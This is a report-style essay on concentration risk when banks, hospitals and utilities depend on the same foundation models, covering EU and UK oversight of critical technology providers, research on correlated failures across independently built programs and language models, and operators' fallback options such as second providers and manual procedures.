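Hospitals are especially hard to survey because a foundation model may be built into their patient-record software. A hospital that never bought a model would probably name its software supplier if a regulator asked about AI providers. Suppose 60 out of 100 hospitals use one supplier's record system and the other 40 use another's. The index calculated from the survey would be 0.52. If both suppliers rent the same model, an outage of that model would affect all 100 hospitals, so the index for the model is 1 and expected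 harm under the square rule is almost twice the estimate based on the survey.

Asking the suppliers of medical record software which models they use would be simpler than asking each hospital, since a few companies could answer for many hospitals. Scanning hospitals from outside, as researchers did during the CrowdStrike outage, can show that a system has stopped responding but not which model it runs on.

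National percentages could also mislead in these sectors, because help usually comes from nearby. If a model serves 10% of a country's hospitals and they are all in one region, its failure may leave patients there with no working hospital within reach. The national figure would be the same if those hospitals were hundreds of miles apart. The same problem applies to neighbouring electricity companies that lend each other repair crews. Water may be different, because a household cannot switch to another company's pipes. Two water companies that fail together may therefore do little more harm than two that fail in different months, unless they rely on the same emergency staff or equipment.

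The lack of data on utilities also matters to financial supervisors. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that if an AI system running an energy grid or telecom network failed, digital payments and trading could stop and a financial crisis could quickly follow. A bank could lose its payment service this way without using any AI itself, so even a complete survey of banks' own models would not include this dependency.

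## How the EU and the UK oversee critical providers

Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left each bank to manage its own suppliers. A survey can show regulators that hundreds of banks depend on one supplier, but it gives them no power over that supplier. The EU and the UK have now added direct oversight of some suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. The UK's rules, made under powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, took effect the same month.

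The EU calls a designated supplier a "critical ICT (information and communications technology) third-party provider", or CTPP. The UK calls one a "critical third party", or CTP. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a company that specialises in foundation models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How the EU decides who is critical

DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The three European Supervisory Authorities (one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets) use these registers to find suppliers that many firms share. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the tests. In the first step, a provider has to pass all four of these:

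- It supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in some category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms hold 10% or more of the category's assets.
- It supports such functions at one global systemically important bank, at three banks from the next tier of importance, or at one bank from that tier with an especially high score.
- It also supports them at one systemic trading venue, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or at three systemic firms of other kinds.
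- At least 10% of the firms in some category could find no other provider with enough capacity, or would find it very hard to move.

The second step requires judgement. The authorities consider how badly customers would suffer if the service stopped, whether important services depend on the same subcontractors, whether the large firms that rely on the provider also rely on one another, and whether real alternatives exist.

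These tests suit cloud companies better than model developers. They count only customers that use a service for critical or important functions, so a developer whose model only drafted emails would score zero even if every bank in Europe used it. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 banks use a developer's model, but only 80 use it for critical functions. The developer would fail the first test among banks because 8% is below the threshold, even if those 80 banks held 40% of all bank assets. A developer whose important customers were all banks would fail the third test, however many banks it served.

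The authorities also apply the thresholds to one provider at a time. If ten developers each served 9% of the firms in every category, none would qualify, even if all ten models made the same mistakes.

The authorities published their first list, which has 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they notified the companies beforehand and gave them a chance to object. The companies include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, IBM, London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services, according to Muvija M and Young's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *DORA* that some companies that arguably meet the criteria are missing. It adds that a global outage on the day of publication showed how much firms depend on suppliers further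 down the chain.

The authorities are supposed to update the list every year, but there appears to be no 2026 list yet. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. They gave no timetable and announced no new designations. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said some AI companies were interested in joining.

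A company can itself apply to be designated as critical, and the European Commission (2024) has specified what the application must contain. A developer might apply if banks found it easier to approve a supplier that regulators oversee.

### What happens when a provider refuses

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated provider, with a team that includes staff from national supervisors. DORA (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law) allows the lead overseer to demand contracts, security audits, incident reports and details of subcontractors. The overseer can also summon the provider's representatives, enter the provider's offices and seal its records. It makes recommendations within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection.

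The overseer can impose a daily penalty on a provider that withholds information, blocks an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. The maximum is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €270,000 a day and at most €50 million in total, or 0.5% of a year's turnover. A large cloud company could afford this, but the overseer would normally publish the penalty, which might worry the company's customers.

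These penalties do not apply to a provider that answers questions and admits inspectors but rejects a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer can publish the company's name and what it has failed to do. National supervisors also tell banks and other customers about the risk, and those customers must take it into account. If a customer does too little, its supervisor can, as a last resort, order it to suspend its use of the service or end the contract.

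That last power would be hard to use. If supervisors ordered 200 banks to stop using a model on the same day, they would cause the joint failure that oversight is meant to prevent. This risk applies to every provider under oversight, because a provider only qualifies if many of its customers would struggle to replace it. DORA allows partial suspensions, so supervisors could start with new uses or with the customers that have alternatives. But a provider has less reason to fear a suspension order if it knows its customers cannot leave.

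Location also limits the overseer's powers. It can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the authority in that country, once notified, does not object. Otherwise it must work from the documents it can get. DORA requires designated providers to have a subsidiary in the EU, but Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Such limits would matter even more for a model developer that does its training and safety testing in California and has only a sales office in Dublin.

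### Four companies in the UK

The UK has no numerical thresholds for designation. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that the Treasury can designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them. It usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA. The Treasury expects each decision to take about six months, half of which is for the company to respond.

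The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Treasury described to Parliament as the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) lists the areas the rules cover: governance, supply chains, cyber resilience, changes to services, and the handling and reporting of incidents. A CTP must also test whether it could keep its most important services running through severe but plausible disruption, and send the regulators a yearly self-assessment of its compliance. During a major incident, it must keep the regulators and its customers informed. If a CTP breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly, impose conditions on its services or ban it from serving financial firms. A ban would have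 the same drawback as an EU order to suspend a service.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers the regime can cover | Technology suppliers | Suppliers of any kind |
| Numerical thresholds | Yes | No |
| Firms' registers of supplier contracts | In use since the first designations | Yearly submissions from 18 March 2027 |
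| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Number of companies | 19 | 4 |
| Specialist model developers | None | None |

A short list of critical providers can be reasonable. Suppose four equally reliable providers serve 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of firms. If harm grows with the square of the number of firms failing together, the two largest account for about 83% of the expected harm from outages, although they serve only 70% of firms. The case for a short list is weaker if all four depend on the same small supplier, because its failure could then affect customers of all of them.

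In January 2026, before the UK had designated any providers, its regulators signed a memorandum of understanding with the European Supervisory Authorities to share information and coordinate oversight. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now on both the EU and UK lists, so a regulator that finds a weakness in one of their services can warn its counterparts. The memorandum does not add companies to either list.

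### What Parliament asked for

In its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the Treasury Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee said it did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use powers it had held for more than a year. It also accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

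The government replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It did not promise to designate an AI company. The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026) and argued that existing rules already apply to firms that use AI.

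The July designations met the committee's deadline for cloud companies. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed them and said the government might eventually need to consider designating specific AI firms. This was softer than the January position.

### Whether oversight of a cloud company reaches its models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also sell other companies' models through their clouds, so some model developers do fall under at least one of the two regimes. That does not settle whether the overseers will examine the models.

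In the UK, the Treasury designates a legal entity, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited, and tells it which of its services are important enough for the regulators to oversee. The FCA says oversight concentrates on those services, not the company's whole business. The FCA's public list gives only company names and dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overseen services include a hosted model.

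For models from other developers, oversight depends largely on who contracts with whom. Suppose a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through AWS. AWS is the bank's supplier, and Anthropic supplies AWS. The overseers can ask AWS how it manages that relationship, what incidents have occurred and how it would cope without Claude, but they cannot use their powers over AWS to inspect how Anthropic trains or tests the model.

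If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, which runs it on rented cloud computers, overseeing the cloud company may make those computers more reliable. But it gives the overseers no authority over Anthropic, which is the cloud company's customer. A third bank might buy fraud software from a small vendor that sends the bank's data to Claude. The vendor is probably too small to designate, and at most the cloud company is under direct oversight.

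The EU partly addresses this last case. Under the Commission's regulation, the authorities should also assess subcontractors and designate those that meet the criteria. A developer could therefore qualify because of the banks it serves through other companies' products. The authorities would first have to identify those banks, which is difficult if the banks do not know which model their software uses.

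The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that regulators can do little about a model's developer by overseeing the cloud companies that offer the model. The EU already oversaw all three cloud companies that offered Fable 5, but their customers still lost access to it.

### Designating developers now or later

The best argument for designating developers now is that regulators move more slowly than companies adopt new technology. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight of them. The first designations came five years later. Most of that time went on passing the law and writing the rules, so designating a developer now would be much quicker, but if the regulators recommended one today, the Treasury would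 normally decide around mid-2027, and the company would then need time to run its first tests.

Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms do not yet use generative AI or AI agents in a way that presents systemic risk, but that the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review, an independent report for the FCA, expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030. If both are right, overseers who wait for the evidence will begin learning how a model developer works when a failure would already do serious damage.

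Early oversight could also influence how banks connect to a model before the connections become expensive to change. For example, a developer could agree to keep old model versions available for a fixed period. No single bank has much reason to bargain for protections that mainly benefit other banks' customers.

However, the criteria probably do not yet allow regulators to designate a model developer. Both regimes apply to providers that important functions already depend on, and in 2024 British firms reported that only about 2% of their AI uses were both based on foundation models and highly material. That figure is probably out of date, but in 2026 only a small minority of firms expected to let AI agents execute trades or initiate payments within a year. A developer could reasonably object to designation on the grounds that banks operated without its models until recently.

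Designation might also increase concentration if it leads cautious banks to choose designated developers over smaller rivals. The Treasury says designation implies no judgement about a supplier's quality or reliability, but customers may still see it as an endorsement. Morgan Lewis expects designated providers to argue that banks need fewer contractual controls over a company that regulators already oversee.

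The market is also changing quickly, so a list of critical providers could become outdated. A list from early 2025 might have been dominated by OpenAI, whose share of the largest banks' disclosed AI uses has since fallen. The Treasury can remove companies from its list and the EU revises its list yearly, which reduces this problem.

Given the evidence from 2026, waiting to designate developers is easier to defend than waiting to find out who depends on them. Supervisors can collect that information without designating anyone. The UK could also state in advance what level of dependence would lead it to act, as the EU already does with its thresholds, so that developers and banks could prepare. The EU could accept a developer that volunteers for designation, so that overseers gain experience with a willing company first.

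### How the rules would handle a failure

Both regimes are strongest on ordinary outages. Before its October 2025 outage, AWS might have learned from a test of severe disruption that it had no procedure for reconnecting so many servers at once. The UK's communication rules are also meant to prevent breakdowns like the one that stopped AWS customers from opening support cases. AWS was on neither list at the time, so nobody knows whether oversight would have helped.

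Withdrawals are harder for regulators to address. No European regulator could have overruled the US government's order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, even if Anthropic had been on both the EU and UK lists of critical providers. An overseer could have required the company to plan for such an order, perhaps by finding a reliable way to check customers' nationality. That might have kept American customers connected, but European banks would still have lost the model.

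Oversight could most easily reduce failures caused by harmful model updates. The UK has rules on how CTPs manage changes to their services, and an EU overseer could recommend that a provider release updates in stages and announce any change in a model's settings. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases only after its 2024 outage. But the UK rules and EU recommendations would apply to a model's developer only if regulators had designated it, or to a cloud company hosting the model if regulators counted the model among its important services.

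The rules on cyber resilience and supply chains help against attacks that use stolen passwords or unprotected servers. They may do little about a backdoor planted through the training data, since ordinary tests can miss it. Attacks are also only part of the problem. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, while malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents.

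Both regimes have a gap for open-weight models. A bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers may have no service contract with the developer. The model might then never appear in a register of contracts, and an overseer would have no continuing service to examine.

### When the model stays up and is wrong

Rules about continuity of service mostly don't address a model that keeps running but gives every bank the same wrong answer. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services that a critical third party provides. A fraud model that answers every request within a second is resilient in this sense, even if it misses the same type of fraud at every bank that uses it.

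DORA leaves more room to consider errors as well as outages. It refers to the "stability, continuity or quality" of financial services, and lead overseers examine the quality of a provider's service, among other matters. But the detailed criteria for designation concern what would happen if the service stopped, which could exclude a model whose errors are more dangerous than its absence. Suppose banks could replace a fraud model with staff for a week with little disruption, but the model misses one type of fraud for a year. An assessor who considered only a stoppage would rate the model as unimportant.

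Overseers also have no obvious standard to apply. Engineers can agree on how long a database may be unavailable, but an acceptable error rate for a general-purpose model is much harder to set because the developer does not know whether a customer will use it to summarise meetings or to approve loans.

Regulators therefore leave it mainly to the banks to deal with models' wrong answers. The Bank of England's principles on model risk, issued in 2023, require banks to manage the risks of the models they use, and the FCA has its own rules on governance and consumer protection. These requirements can work well at a single bank. But if 50 banks each test the same fraud model and accept that it misses 1% of fraudulent payments, none of them learns that the other 49 miss the same payments.

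A supervisor could find this out without designating any provider, by giving all 50 banks the same set of test payments and comparing which ones they miss. The test would work equally well for open-weight models and for software whose vendor keeps its suppliers secret. It would also catch mistakes that models from different developers share.

The nearest official work so far concerns trading. Breeden says that the Bank is developing simulations with other countries' authorities to learn when AI agents might trade alike and make a crisis worse. It is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. Neither project depends on the CTP regime, and the Bank has not committed to the separate AI stress test that the Treasury Committee recommended.

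### Nobody sees the total exposure

A developer knows who pays for its model and how much they use it, but may not know what they use it for. If the customer is a software company that serves 200 banks, the developer may see only one account. A bank knows what its tools are for but cannot see other banks' contracts.

An EU supervisor has the most information. It has the registers from every financial firm, which include the functions that each service supports, and it can demand further details from designated providers. For a cloud company, it could combine the two to get a fairly complete picture. For a model developer, it has just the registers, which are only as complete as each firm's knowledge of its own software. That knowledge seems incomplete, since the European Central Bank was still urging firms in November 2026 to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers, according to Paperjam's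 *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

The UK regulators will have less information until March 2027, when firms must start submitting annual registers of their important suppliers. The same reform will change how firms report operational incidents. The registers and incident reports should help the regulators decide which suppliers to recommend for designation. Regulators can tell from a register that two products share a model only if it records each product's model as well as its vendor.

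Even perfect registers would cover only finance. A developer that serves 8% of banks, 30% of hospitals and half of all electricity companies might look unimportant to every financial supervisor. No authority in the EU or the UK appears to have the job of adding up a developer's customers across sectors. DORA lets financial supervisors consult the authorities that oversee the same provider under the EU's general cybersecurity law, but this is voluntary and limited to cases where the supervisors are considering whether to make firms suspend a service.

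### Hospitals, electricity and water

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, covers hospitals, energy and water companies, and applies directly to cloud providers. Operators must manage the security of their supply chains and give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. EU countries can also jointly assess the risks of a particular supply chain, which is the closest NIS2 comes to addressing shared dependence. But NIS2 has no equivalent of DORA's list of suppliers chosen because so many operators would fail with them.

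The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists these new reporting obligations among the main developments of the third quarter of 2026. They could give many hospitals an early warning about a security flaw in a product they share, but not about a model that misreads referrals, because that is not a security flaw.

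In the UK, regulations from 2018 place similar security duties on essential services and cloud providers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to those services. A company that supplies software to many hospitals could then have direct duties, much as a cloud company now does in finance.

The United States has separate rules for each sector. Federal banking agencies can examine companies that perform services for banks. A standard for electricity companies requires them to have a plan for cyber risks when they buy equipment and software for important control systems, but it does not bind their suppliers. In health care, federal law requires companies that handle patients' records to protect them and to plan for emergencies. Change Healthcare was already subject to that law when criminals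 attacked it in 2024, but the law gave it the same duties as other companies handling patients' records, regardless of how many hospitals depended on it.

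## Whether a second model or a manual fallback reduces the risk

Without waiting for regulators, an operator can keep a second model ready or train staff to do the work by hand. How much this helps depends on how often the fallback fails at the same time as the system it replaces. Software engineers began measuring such simultaneous failures in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

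Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicted that separately written programs would tend to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers gave each program different tests to avoid filtering out shared mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

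Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. In their first analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

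### What the critics disputed

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent this multi-version method, and some of his former students said the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had not tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test 20 programs from four universities for independence, and it also found that failures were not independent.

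Extra versions were still useful in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, whereas an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

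Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this particular problem. They objected to relying on the method where lives depend on extreme reliability, as in aircraft systems that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

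Disagreement between two versions can also serve as an alarm. The Airbus A310's flap controls compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected the system if they differed too much, which was acceptable because the crew could land safely without it. A hospital could send a letter to a nurse whenever two models disagree about its urgency. This would not catch mistakes that both models share, and it only works if a nurse has time to read the letter.

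### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested programs that AI coding agents wrote from the 1986 specification. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

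The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle. It occurred in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

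A majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one of the 48 programs caused more than half of the failures behind the 387 average, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the gain therefore came from outvoting a single outlier. Voting protects well against one supplier's bad version, but much less against a mistake that many models make.

### Votes and checks between language models

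A majority vote cannot be right if every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. No system that picks one of these models' answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The best single model scored 83.6%, which left room for improvement. In a smaller test with 15 models, however, four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question gained little or nothing over always using the best one.

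For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options, there were ten that no model got right. With enough models and only four options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of models look safer than it would be when reading referral letters.

Adding weaker models can also reduce accuracy. On a hard test, the majority vote of three models was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. On another test, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that a vote of 15 models did worse than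 the best one, and recommends better models or access to the legal sources instead of a vote.

A second model may be more useful as a checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They define the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model reads 80% of letters correctly, and 90% of the readings the checker accepts are correct, the gain is ten percentage points.

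The gain from checking was largest when the checker came from a different family of models, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More accurate models were worse at checking their own work but better at checking other families'. Checking helped most in maths and logic, so the gain may be smaller for a hospital or a bank, whose models mostly deal with facts and documents. The measure assumes that the first model can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. If a hospital sent rejected letters to a nurse instead, it would need to know how many correct readings the checker rejects.

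### Training models that do not fail together

Developers could try to train models whose errors do not overlap, instead of combining finished models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove when this is possible with a single set of training data. One of their examples is a person who applies to several banks for a loan and needs only one bank to judge them correctly. The worst outcome is therefore that every bank's model is wrong about them.

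Suppose a newly trained model has a probability q of misjudging this applicant. If k banks each train a model on separate data, all k models misjudge the applicant with probability qᵏ. For three banks and a q of 5%, that is 1 in 8,000.

If the banks have only one dataset between them, training another model on it may correct a mistake caused by the random choices made in training the first, since those choices will be different. But if the mistake comes from the data, perhaps because it includes nobody like the applicant, every model trained on that data is likely to repeat it.

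The main theorem shows how repeated training can help. It requires q to be below one half and training to be stable. Stable here means that if the random choices stay the same and only the dataset changes, the verdict on any given applicant stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ρ, the dataset is one for which:

P(all k wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, this limit is 0.8% for three models and 0.03% for five. The proof uses a table with a row for each set of random choices and a column for each dataset. Stability means that most entries in a row agree. At most a fraction 2q of the rows can have more than half their entries wrong. On a typical dataset, at most a fraction √ρ of the rows depart from their usual answer. Training a new model amounts to picking a row at random, and all k models fail only if each pick lands on a row that is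 mostly wrong or departs from its usual answer.

The theorem guarantees nothing for the other datasets, which could be up to 10% of them in this example. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, extra models cannot make up for missing data. Suppose a dataset includes on average one person from a small group of good borrowers. About 37% of such datasets will include nobody from the group, and every model may then reject everyone in the group. Reducing that share to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data. If each model may err on up to 1% of cases, the theorem applies to any number of models below 50.

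Stable training also needs a lot of data, with the amount growing at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore say that collecting more data and training each model on a separate part of it is usually more practical. Their proofs cover yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, so they do not directly apply to models that write text.

They also consider what happens when several organisations adapt one pretrained model. Suppose one foundation model in ten has a flaw that makes every adapted copy misread a certain kind of letter, and the other nine never misread it. The chance that three hospitals would all misread such a letter is 1 in 1,000 if they use independently trained models and 1 in 10 if they share one. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally could not fix the flaw. The benchmark tests showed that real foundation models are not fully independent, so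 the benefit of using three of them would be smaller than this.

### What each measure protects against

An operator usually cannot retrain a foundation model, but it can prepare for shared failures in several other ways. None of them works equally well against all four kinds.

| Measure | Service stops or someone withdraws it | New version changes behaviour | Same wrong answer | Compromised model |
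|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Yes, if the model and cloud both differ | Yes, once someone notices | Partly | Yes, once someone notices |
| Open-weight model on site | Yes | Yes | No | Only later tampering by way of the provider |
| Fixed versions, staggered updates | No | Yes | No | Only a bad update that shows quickly |
| Simpler software | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, once someone notices |
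| Trained staff | Yes, within their capacity | Yes, once someone notices | Partly | Yes, once someone notices |

A second provider helps in an outage only if it does not depend on the first one's model or cloud. An operator should ask both vendors which model and cloud they use, and require them to give notice before changing either. Even two unrelated models can make the same mistakes. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models with different pre-training origins agreed on a wrong answer about as often (44%) as models with the same origin (42%).

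An open-weight model kept on site stays available during a cloud outage or after the provider withdraws it, and it does not change until the operator replaces it. But the operator needs its own hardware and people who can run it. If the published file has a defect or backdoor, the provider cannot repair the operator's copy remotely. A hospital that could not afford to run a large model for everything might keep a smaller one for urgent referrals only.

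Staggered updates limit how many operators a bad version reaches. If 20 hospitals update in four weekly groups of five, a fault that appears within a week stops five hospitals instead of 20. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail, the harm falls from 400 units to 25. Staggering helps much less with a fault that takes two months to notice or a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It also makes the last group wait three weeks for a security fix, so urgent repairs may need a faster schedule. Fixed versions give operators time to test a replacement, but only until the provider retires the old version.

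Simpler software might mark a letter as urgent if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "chest pain". It can run on an ordinary computer without an outside provider, and its mistakes are probably quite different from a language model's. But it would miss many urgent letters that use other words. Banks have an advantage because many still use older prediction methods alongside foundation models. Keeping one of those older methods working could be cheaper than building a fallback later.

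Staff do not depend on any model or cloud, and they may notice an answer that makes no sense. Their main limit is volume. Suppose a hospital receives 600 referral letters a day and can free enough nurses to read 200. A one-day outage leaves a backlog of 400 letters, which the tool can probably clear when it returns. A 19-day withdrawal, like the one in June 2026, would leave 7,600.

Some manual fallbacks require a whole sector to prepare. For example, a shop can take card payments during an outage only if its bank and the card network support offline payments. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports a survey of 25 central banks in which 92% said such options were unavailable or limited.

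### What it takes to switch

No one appears to have published measurements of how long a bank, hospital or utility needs to move important work to another foundation model, or how much the move costs. The closest evidence comes from other technology, such as the attack on Change Healthcare, after which one medical practice needed weeks to connect to other clearinghouses.

The work of switching models depends partly on how an operator uses the model's output. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* explains that an insurer can keep its pricing formula unchanged only if the new model's outputs have the same meaning as the old model's and a compatible format. Embeddings usually don't meet these conditions because their individual numbers have no meaning outside the model that produced them. An insurer that switched embedding models would have to refit the formula, which requires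 data on past claims and time to check the results.

Switching should be easier if the insurer has the model fill in named fields, such as the age of a roof or the type of an injury. The fields need precise definitions, because one model might record a patient's report of pain as an injury while another records one only after a diagnosis. But a few fields cannot hold everything in a claim file. An insurer could use embeddings for most of its work and keep, as a fallback, a version of the formula that needs only named fields.

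Staff who rely on AI may also need time to relearn the work, but nobody seems to have measured this loss of skill among the people operators would need in an outage. A hospital could easily measure it by having nurses sort a few dozen letters without the tool each month and tracking their speed and accuracy.

### When everyone switches at once

A fallback that works for one operator may not work for hundreds at once. Suppose a provider that handles 40% of all requests goes down, and the other providers could each handle a fifth more than they do now. Their spare capacity is 12% of all requests, so they could take on only 30% of the failed provider's requests. An operator that had tested its fallback on an ordinary day would not have discovered this shortage, because the other providers would have had plenty of room.

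There appears to be no documented case of many operators overloading a backup foundation model by switching to it together, but AWS's recovery in October 2025 stalled when too many servers tried to reconnect at once. An operator can pay a second provider to reserve capacity for it. This only works if the provider has not sold the same capacity to several customers, assuming they would never all need it at once. Operators could also decide in advance which tasks to move. If banks left their meeting summaries until the next day, there would be more capacity for hospitals' urgent referrals.

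Manual fallbacks have the same problem when operators share a source of backup staff. Ten hospitals may each plan to call the same agency for extra nurses, and the agency may have enough for only two.

### Adding the shared failure to an operator's assessment

In the earlier example, each tool fails in 1% of weeks and β is 0.1. If one hospital has lost its referral tool, there is an 11% chance that the hospital across town has lost its tool too. An assessor who ignored the shared model would put that chance at 1%.

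The figure could be much higher for long failures, which matter most. Suppose one in 50 separate faults lasts more than a day, compared with one in five shared faults. Just over half of the hospital's long failures would then be shared, so the other hospital would also be down in about half the cases where the queue became serious.

No one knows the real values, but the hospital can still plan by assuming that every nearby hospital loses the same model in the same hour, and removing from its plan any help that might then be unavailable. It should plan for outages of several lengths, since nurses who can cope for an afternoon may not cope for three weeks. It should also plan for a model that stays up but gives wrong answers, because then nobody would know when to start the fallback.

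A single hospital cannot test this plan properly because it cannot create the demand that other hospitals would add. A regulator or health authority could ask all the hospitals in a region to run their fallbacks during the same hour while their normal tools continued to make the real decisions. Patients would be at little risk, and the second provider would receive the combined load. The test could also show whether several fallbacks use the same cloud or login service. The organisers could test for wrong answers by giving every hospital the same few letters that the model is known to misread and checking whether anyone reports the mistakes.

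### Sector-wide exercises so far

Financial authorities already rehearse responses to cyberattacks together. The G7's group of cyber experts completed a cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that in October G7 finance ministers approved exercises in which officials will talk through attacks on banks carried out with the most advanced AI. About 60 representatives of Swiss and Liechtenstein financial institutions practised responding to a cyberattack in Geneva, according to Inside IT's *Finanzbranche trainiert den Ernstfall bei Cyberangriffen* (2026).

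No public account appears to describe an exercise in 2025 or 2026 that simulated many operators losing the same foundation model. Cyberattack exercises can still help officials practise sharing information and making decisions quickly. But talking through a scenario will not reveal that two banks' fallback models run in the same cloud unless a participant already knows it. Organisers could gather this information with little effort by asking each bank, before the exercise, to name the model and cloud behind its main tool and its fallback.
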